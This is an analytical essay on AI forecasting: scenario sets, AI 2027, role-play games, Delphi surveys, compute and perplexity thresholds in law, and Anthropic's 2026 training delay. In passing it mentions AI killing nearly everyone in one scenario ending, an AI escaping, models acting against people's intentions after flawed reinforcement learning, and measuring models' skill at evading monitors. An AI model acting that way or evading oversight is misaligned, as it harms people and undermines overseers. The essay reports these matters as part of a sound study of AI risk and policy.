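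The 2023 set has a different weakness. It rates its five scenarios from 1 to 5 on how widely available advanced AI would be, and gives each one either a 1 or a 5. The actual result is in between, with a few American companies leading while Chinese companies release good models that anyone can download. Building scenarios from extremes makes the contrasts between them clear, but planners can easily miss a mixed outcome like this one.

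The Government Office for Science expects the real future to combine elements of all its scenarios. This is sensible advice for planners, but it means almost no outcome could prove the set wrong. Single scenarios are easier to check, especially when they include dates.

### AI 2027

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with Lifland, Scott Alexander and two others in April 2025. It is one detailed story with two endings, supported by separate forecasts of computing power, AI research and other subjects. The team also ran about 25 role-play exercises. Kokotajlo and Lifland described themselves as "highly uncertain" and hoped the story would "rhyme with reality".

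| Date in the story | Event |
|---|---|
| 2025 | Companies sell AI agents that are impressive but unreliable |
| Late 2026 | AI has doubled the speed at which the leading American company improves its algorithms |
| January 2027 | A new model triples that speed |
| February 2027 | China steals the model |
| March 2027 | AI is better at programming than the best engineers |
| September 2027 | AI is better at AI research than the best researchers |
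| Around the end of 2027 | Superintelligence |
| 2030 | In one ending, AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, a small American group keeps control of it |

People took *AI 2027* seriously partly because of Kokotajlo's record. In 2021 he had written a similar story, *What 2026 Looks Like*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, that story later read like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of the next four years. Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge.

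So far *AI 2027* has been roughly right about the speed-up in research, but its figures for computing power have been far too high. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, Cotra's arithmetic implies that the company's algorithms were improving about three times as fast in October 2026 as in the recent past. That is close to the speed-up in the scenario, though AI may be responsible for only part of it. But the scenario's leading company had already trained a model with 10²⁷ operations by late 2025 and was preparing to use ten times as many, while most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed fewer than 10²⁶.

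Their own dates have moved in both directions. In their December 2025 model, Kokotajlo's median date was late 2029 for an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. The Irish Examiner reported in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* that the authors now expected such AI in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. AI Futures Project wrote in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the coverage contained substantial errors.

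The title caused some confusion, because a forecaster's most likely year can be earlier than her median. Suppose she gives superhuman AI an 18% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, with lower chances in later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2030, when the total first passes 50%. The authors' medians were already later than 2027 when they published, so anyone who compared the title with their new medians overstated how much their forecasts had changed.

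AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) soon moved Kokotajlo's median earlier, to mid-2028. The December revision, which some journalists had treated as a retreat, had lasted about three months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put actual progress at about 70% to 90% of the speed in the story, and by November the group's forecasters all considered 2027 likely if nobody deliberately slowed down.

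### The criticism of AI 2027 and the reply

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that a long chain of events is improbable even if each link is plausible. If a story needs ten things to happen, and each has an 80% chance once the previous ones have happened, the whole story has a chance of about 11%. This is a good reason to doubt that the story will come true in detail, but a weaker reason to doubt its general conclusion, because AI could surpass people by many other routes.

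A physicist who writes as titotal made a more technical criticism in June 2025. One version of the authors' model assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. Under that assumption, the starting point hardly affects the date. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and AI needs ten doublings to become a superhuman programmer. The total time is

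40 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 26 months

If AI starts out about a thousand times worse and needs 20 doublings, the answer is 35 months, only nine months longer. With a constant doubling time, the worse start would add 40 months. The result therefore depended mostly on the choice of curve, and titotal argued that the past data gave little support for that curve.

Lifland accepted several of titotal's points and corrected the model. He defended the shape of the curve by arguing that time horizons must eventually rise faster than exponentially, because an AI that could do any task a person can, however long it takes, would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. This is a reasonable argument that the curve bends upwards at some point, but it does not show when. The later evidence of faster doubling supports Lifland somewhat, but a single drop in the doubling time from seven months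 to about four does not show that each doubling is shorter than the last.

Other readers worried about reflexivity, in this case the risk that a story in which America must beat China to superintelligence could encourage the race it warns about. Its writers clearly did not want a race, but they can't control which part of the story a government remembers.

### Role-play

In a written scenario, the author decides what China or a rival company does, while in a role-play game that decision belongs to a player who wants to win. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, compares ways of thinking about future AI and considers workshops and role-play perhaps the most promising. Novelists have to entertain, and they like to give AI a body. Individual experts know a lot but tend to see the future through their own discipline. Surveys record what people believe but not why.

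Avin's work led to *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which teams play governments and AI companies. They choose what to research, whom to cooperate with and how much to spend on safety, and facilitators decide the consequences. Ross Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) reviewed 43 games played over four years. Races between the teams were usually destabilising, and good outcomes tended to require cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete. Agreements were common but fragile, and theft of AI technology often mattered.

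These results are evidence of how intelligent people behave under the game's rules, but not of how often a real race would end badly, because the designers decided how dangerous the technology was and what safety research achieved. If 30 of the 43 games had ended in disaster, that wouldn't mean the real risk was 70%. The games are better evidence of how players reason. For example, a player who signs a treaty and then cheats on it has found a weakness that its drafters may have missed.

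RAND's Day After AGI exercises use a format RAND developed for nuclear crises in the early 1990s. Players act as senior officials in a future emergency, then return to the present and recommend what the government should do beforehand. Their recommendations changed with the definition of AGI and how much warning they had.

Officials who imagine AGI as an excellent remote worker will think about unemployment and tax, while those who imagine a system that can break into any computer will think about defence. Two years' warning would give them time to write new laws and train inspectors, but with only a week they would have to rely on the laws and staff they already have. A government that has a plan "for AGI" but has not specified what the system can do or how much warning it expects may have several incompatible plans.

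### New uses for Delphi

Researchers still use Delphi surveys to study AI, and a 2025 review covered 13 of them. Some organisers now use the method to rank policies or research questions, which doesn't involve predicting dates that could prove wrong.

Gruetzemacher and four colleagues used the Delphi method in 2020 to develop a research agenda, *Forecasting AI Progress*, which has the same main title as the report on the 2019 survey. They invited 32 experts in forecasting, economics and related fields. Fifteen suggested research questions and methods, and 12 of them then rated the full list from 1 to 5. The questions averaged 3.83 for importance and 3.35 for feasibility. High priorities included checking old forecasts, finding better measures of progress and making forecasts useful for decisions.

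The panel favoured statistical methods, supplemented by judgement, and the record since 2020 mostly supports that choice. But with only 12 raters, one person changing a 3 to a 5 moves the average by 0.17, so the exact order of the list means little.

The Millennium Project, an international network of futurists, used Delphi to study how the world should govern AGI. It first collected answers from 55 specialists to 22 questions, then asked a larger panel to rate possible rules and institutions. Theodore Gordon, who ran RAND's 1964 study with Helmer, co-founded the network and helped invent the "real-time" Delphi it used. In this version, participants see the group's current answers online as soon as they respond and can return to change their own, so there are no separate rounds.

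A real-time survey is much faster than posting questionnaires every two months, but it worsens a problem Dalkey and Brown found, which is that agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy once people have seen each other's answers. The organisers can recover independent opinions only if they save everyone's first response. On policy questions, agreement may still be useful in itself, since a treaty needs support as well as merit. But a panel of people who chose to spend their time on AGI governance is likely to favour more of it than the governments that would have to sign the treaty.

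Some researchers have replaced the experts in Delphi studies with language models. In 2025 Francesco Bertolotti and Luca Mari ran a simulated Delphi of this kind on the future of generative AI. Human experts can tire or drop out, but simulated ones don't. Bertolotti and Mari warned that the results depended on the models' biases, on their out-of-date knowledge and on how the exercise began.

Simulated experts also tend to make the same mistakes. If each panellist's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two panellists have correlation r, the variance of the average of n answers is

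σ² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

If the errors of 100 people have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, the typical error of their average is less than half that of one person. With 100 copies of a model and a correlation of 0.9, averaging reduces the typical error by only 5%. Giving the copies different roles, such as Chinese economist and British engineer, will help only if they then make different errors. A simulated panel may be a cheap way to find badly worded questions before asking real experts.

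### Joining scenarios to forecasts

In *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher proposed combining the two approaches. Forecasters would first draw a map of technologies that could lead to transformative AI, with arrows showing which depend on others. They would then collect estimates from surveys, trends and tournaments and use expert judgement to put probabilities and dates on the map. He called this last step "judgmental distillation mapping". Planners would use the map to choose a strategy, then use the strategy to decide which forecasts to improve.

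Suppose that automated research needs both reliable agents and systems that keep learning, and that forecasters give the first a 70% chance of existing by 2030 and the second a 60% chance. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 42%. If the same discovery would produce both, that chance could be as high as 60%. Separate survey questions about each technology would not show this difference, and neither would a scenario without probabilities.

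People have to draw the framework's map, so it can include only the paths they think of. The RAND panels of 1964 would have drawn separate paths to translation, diagnosis and IQ tests, and no path on which one program learned all three from text. The framework combines known possibilities better, but it has no special way to find unknown ones. There is also little evidence yet on whether its forecasts would be more accurate than a simple average of the same inputs.

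### Do scenarios improve decisions?

Scenario planners often answer criticism by saying that a scenario need not come true to be useful. Their favourite example is the oil company Shell, whose planners described a sharp rise in oil prices before the crisis of 1973. Shell is said to have reacted faster than its rivals, but this is only one company, and much of the account comes from its own planners.

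Experiments give some support for scenario planning. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) found that it made management students' decisions depend less on how a problem was worded. Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) found that experts judging long-term investments in freight transport tended to prefer more flexible ones after working through several scenarios. The experts did not become less confident in their judgement, although many planners expect scenarios to have that effect.

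Scenarios can also make judgement worse. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported that experts who imagined several futures in detail found each more plausible, and the probabilities they assigned added up to well over 100%. A minister who has just read a vivid account of an AI escaping may overestimate the chance of that accident.

Most of the evidence on AI scenarios shows that people use them, not that they lead to better decisions. British government departments have regularly asked for the official scenarios, and Vice-President JD Vance said in 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. A government could test whether scenarios improve decisions fairly cheaply by giving them to a randomly chosen half of the teams working on similar plans. A few years later, outsiders would judge all the plans without knowing which teams had received the scenarios.

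Even without such a test, the claim that accuracy doesn't matter is too strong. A false assumption shared by every scenario can badly mislead a planner, even if a false detail in one scenario does little harm. CFG's set defines a "powerful" open model as one trained with more than 10²⁷ operations. In one scenario, governments respond to a wave of cyberattacks by banning the open release of models trained with more than 10²⁶. An official who tried out that ban on paper would have thought it strict, but by 2026 it would have allowed the open release of a model trained with as much computing power as most of that year's Claude models.

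## Official reports, legal thresholds and company decisions that rest on AI forecasts, 2023 to 2026

Britain wrote its first AI scenarios for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, where the attending governments commissioned a regular review of the science of advanced AI. Since then, legislators have written assumptions about future AI into law, and at least one company has changed its plans because of what it expected its models to do.

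### The International AI Safety Report

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of the review, came out in February 2026. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, contributed to the report and had full control over its content. By contrast, member governments of the UN's climate panel approve each of its summaries line by line. The Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* notes that the experts make no specific policy recommendations.

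The International AI Safety Report 2026 says that by 2030 AI progress could level off, slow down, continue steadily or accelerate dramatically, and it does not choose among these possibilities. The law firm Trowers explains that the report drew on research by the Forecasting Research Institute and the OECD, which had written similar scenarios. According to Computer Weekly, the report says that shortages of energy, good training data or chips could slow progress, but that record investment shows developers expect more gains. This is a fair summary of the evidence, but it leaves each government to decide which of the four possibilities to spend the most on preparing for.

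The first edition of the International AI Safety Report was outdated before it was published. Its writers stopped work on 5 December 2024, and two weeks later OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model with much better results in programming, mathematics and science. Bengio added a note about it before publication in January 2025. His team issued an update on capabilities in October and another on safeguards in November, because he thought a yearly report could not keep up. In AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, he described "significant leaps in model capabilities" since the first edition.

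The second edition was published fourteen months after writing ended on the first. If time horizons double every four months, they grow elevenfold in that time. The 2026 edition used an estimated doubling time of seven months, and by November METR's figure was 3.6 months.

### Compute thresholds in law

A law on dangerous AI has to specify which models it covers, preferably before anyone has built them. Legislators in Europe and the United States chose to identify these models by their training compute, which developers can calculate in advance.

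| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 (revoked in January 2025) | 10²⁶ | Tell the federal government about training plans and safety tests |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶ | Report serious incidents and, for large companies, publish a safety plan |
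| New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 | 10²⁶ | Similar to California's |

Each threshold rests on the assumption that models trained with more compute are more dangerous. In 2023, American officials chose 10²⁶ operations, about five times what OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, on the assumption that a much more dangerous model would need more than that.

The forecast behind the American threshold has largely failed. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, yet some of these models are far more capable than GPT-4. California's law counts reinforcement learning towards the total, but Anthropic's figure already includes it, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Anthropic's largest models may still be above the threshold.

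凤凰网 reports that Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said relying on the threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵, although it expects this to affect its own models more than most other developers'.

The lower European threshold of 10²⁵ operations will also become outdated. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, they will be 27 times as efficient after three years. A model trained in late 2026 with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations would then match one that needed 10²⁶ in late 2023, but would fall below the European threshold. To keep covering the same level of ability, legislators would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds every year, and each cut would bring in more small developers and harmless models.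 By mid-2025, Epoch AI had already counted over 30 models above 10²⁵.

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the thresholds are only a first filter. A developer can calculate how many operations training will take before there is a model whose abilities can be tested. The European Commission can change its threshold or add a smaller model to the list, and California's law requires a yearly review of its definitions. These arguments are good if officials use their powers about as quickly as the methods improve.

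International agreements may face a harder problem because several proposals depend on inspectors monitoring the largest data centres, and backslashN worries that developers will soon be able to train dangerous models in smaller, unmonitored ones.

### Limits based on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that companies should instead compare their models by perplexity, which is another way of expressing loss. If the loss is L, perplexity is e^L. A loss of 1.94 gives a perplexity of about 7, which means the model is on average as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among seven equally likely ones.

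Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that they would not cross until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Perplexity reflects better training methods as well as larger training runs, so a limit based on it should become outdated more slowly than one based on compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who was unsure about the metric but considered it "directionally much better than just compute".

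凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) ("Anthropic responds to the idea of an AI speed limit") reports that Kaplan welcomed the idea but had three objections. The most serious is that perplexity does not reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

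Kaplan also thought companies could easily evade the limit by changing their training to make the loss look worse without making the model worse. He thought that if a limit restricted only the first stage of training, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

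Ivanov found that about half of the progress in downloadable models came from something other than better prediction of text. If the same is true of private models, a fixed limit would at most halve the speed of progress. The effect would probably be smaller, because his data come from a period when companies had no reason to work around a limit.

Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall ability, its skill at evading monitors and how much it speeds up AI research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed publishing how much of its research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how it divides its computers between uses. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) likewise thinks AI's share of the research and people's ability to monitor it deserve at least as much attention as performance.

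A broader set of measures would be harder to cheat but would give companies more to disagree about. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had explained three proposals for slowing AI to his staff. The article predicted that getting every leading developer to agree on one would be difficult.

### Acting on what a company expects

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, whether the company has observed the speed-up or only expects it. On 10 November 2026, five days after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, the company announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models.

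The main argument for acting on forecasts is that protection takes time. Suppose a company needs six months to install better security, and time horizons double every 3.6 months. If it waits until it observes a dangerous capability, its models' time horizon will have roughly tripled by the time the security is ready. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing down so that risk prevention could keep up. Dangerous capabilities can also be hard to observe. For much of 2026, METR did not have enough hard tasks to measure the best models, so a lack of clear evidence was not very reassuring.

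The main objection is that outsiders can't check a company's expectation, and the company may expect whatever suits it. METR thought Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, so the company had recently erred on the less cautious side. The safety warning also appears in a securities filing, which is an unusual place for one. Companies can be sued for misleading investors, which is a reason to take the statement seriously, but AI that speeds up its own development may attract investors as well as worry them.

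False alarms are another drawback. If a company acts whenever a well-calibrated forecast puts the chance of danger at 30%, about seven in ten alarms will be false. The policy may still be sensible, but employees and officials could stop responding after the third or fourth false alarm.

The case for acting early is strong when the action is easy to reverse or would be useful anyway, as better security would be. It is weaker for permanent restrictions on everyone. A company could also make its forecast checkable by publishing a probability and a date, such as a 70% chance that AI will double the speed of the company's research by June 2027. Outsiders could then calculate a Brier score for the forecast.

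### What Anthropic's training delay changes

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on improving AI. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first.

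The AI Futures Project put these measures into its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because research on better methods continues during the delay.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate how much the waiting periods would delay superintelligence. The table assumes that developers observe the waiting period for every new AI model.

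| Waiting period | AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (Lifland: 60 to 90) | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

During each wait, researchers continue with the previous model, which is only a little worse. If a new model would make research 10% faster, a 60-day wait sets research back by about five and a half days. The loss recurs with every new model, and grows if each one brings a larger improvement than the last.

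Amodei had written that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, but none of these measures provides nearly that much time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared them to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving towards a canyon in fog. Lifland viewed the 14-day wait more favourably, calling it "non-negligible", and thought it would be useful practice for Anthropic.

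The two sets of estimates come from one model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The AI Futures Project also favours a pause in AI research, and small estimates support its view that much more is needed. Nobody can check the estimates directly, because we won't see when the same capabilities would have arrived without the delay. Outsiders also can't be sure how real the delay is. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic would have moved on to later stages of training at that point in its cycle anyway.

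Even so, this kind of forecast is unusually useful because it estimates the effect of a particular decision, and anyone who disagrees can change the model's assumptions and rerun it.

### RAND's advice to decision-makers

In their 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters ask more conditional questions, such as how the expected date of an AI capability would change under a different investment plan or a treaty. They think decision-makers often ignore forecasts because they can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether anything they do would change it.

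Conditional questions need careful wording. If governments usually restrict AI only after a serious accident, a good forecaster will give a higher chance of accidents by 2030 with restrictions than without them, even if the restrictions work. An official could wrongly conclude that restrictions cause accidents. The question should specify a restriction that begins on a fixed date, whatever has happened by then.

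Forecasts are also easy to ignore because they differ so widely. Estimates of the year by which advanced AI has a 50% chance of arriving range from about 2030 to 2116, so an official can find one to support almost any existing plan. RAND proposes treating forecasts as planning cases, which doesn't require agreement on dates. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible, would matter enormously and would be hard to handle without preparation. Sarma and colleagues want governments to plan for the early arrival of AGI in the same way.

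They also recommend setting triggers in advance, meaning observable events that would make officials reconsider their plans. Examples include AI completing several-week software projects without help and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The evidence needed depends on the decision, so safety measures should respond to what AI can do, while help for workers can wait for signs of lost jobs.

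The software trigger may be close. METR's time horizon was about 40 hours in November 2026, and at the recent pace it would double to two working weeks around March 2027. But METR's figure is based on a 50% success rate, and Sarma and colleagues do not specify a rate. A department that adopted this trigger without setting one could spend months arguing about whether it had been met. The research trigger is also imprecise, because "substantially automated" could mean many things.

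Someone must also be required to act on a trigger. The 2016 White House report proposed milestones, but no regular public reports on them followed. Sarma and colleagues think that using forecasts in planning will probably require direction from senior officials. They add that yearly assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the world in the late 2020s, and that events could then make much of their own advice outdated.

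### When companies forecast their own products

Forecasts of AI also affect its development. A prediction that powerful AI is near can attract investors, whose money pays for the researchers and computers that bring it nearer. Sarma and colleagues compare this with Moore's law, which chipmakers turned into a shared roadmap. Gordon Moore called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

AI companies make forecasts and also base their spending on them. Amodei co-wrote OpenAI's 2018 estimate of how fast training compute was growing, and now runs a company that decides how much to spend on training. When he predicts what AI will do in two years, he is partly describing his own plans, so his forecast is not independent, although he may know more than any outsider.

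Forecasts can also be self-defeating. Amodei expects AI to become dangerous, and Anthropic has delayed a training run partly for that reason. If the delay helped to prevent an accident, his warning would look mistaken. Anthropic's shares still rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited in Parekh (2026), *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

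Forecasts can influence the trends they are based on (reflexivity), which makes some of the evidence for early AGI dates weaker than it appears. Sarma and colleagues rate three signals as highly robust: growing compute, growing investment and forecasters' shift towards earlier dates. But a forecast of early AGI can raise investment, which buys more compute, which leads forecasters to expect AGI even sooner. The three signals are therefore not fully independent.

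The most practical way to get some evidence of whether a forecast was good or merely self-fulfilling is to record how much money and computing the forecaster assumed, as well as the result. Suppose she predicts that AI will reach a 40-hour time horizon after $10 billion of spending. If that happens, she understood the technology. If it takes $40 billion because her forecast excited investors, the date may be right, but she underestimated the problem's difficulty. Anthropic's proposed figures on its use of computers would help outsiders run this test, provided that other companies published theirs.

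Forecasts kept sealed until their target date can't influence investors. If they were as accurate as public forecasts from similar people, publicity would probably not explain the accuracy. Researchers could also look at changes in spending unrelated to expectations, such as those caused by a factory fire that cuts the supply of chips. If progress hardly slowed when spending fell, money mattered less than the self-fulfilling account implies.

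Earlier, Japan's Fifth Generation project and the self-driving car companies missed their target dates despite having plenty of confidence and money.
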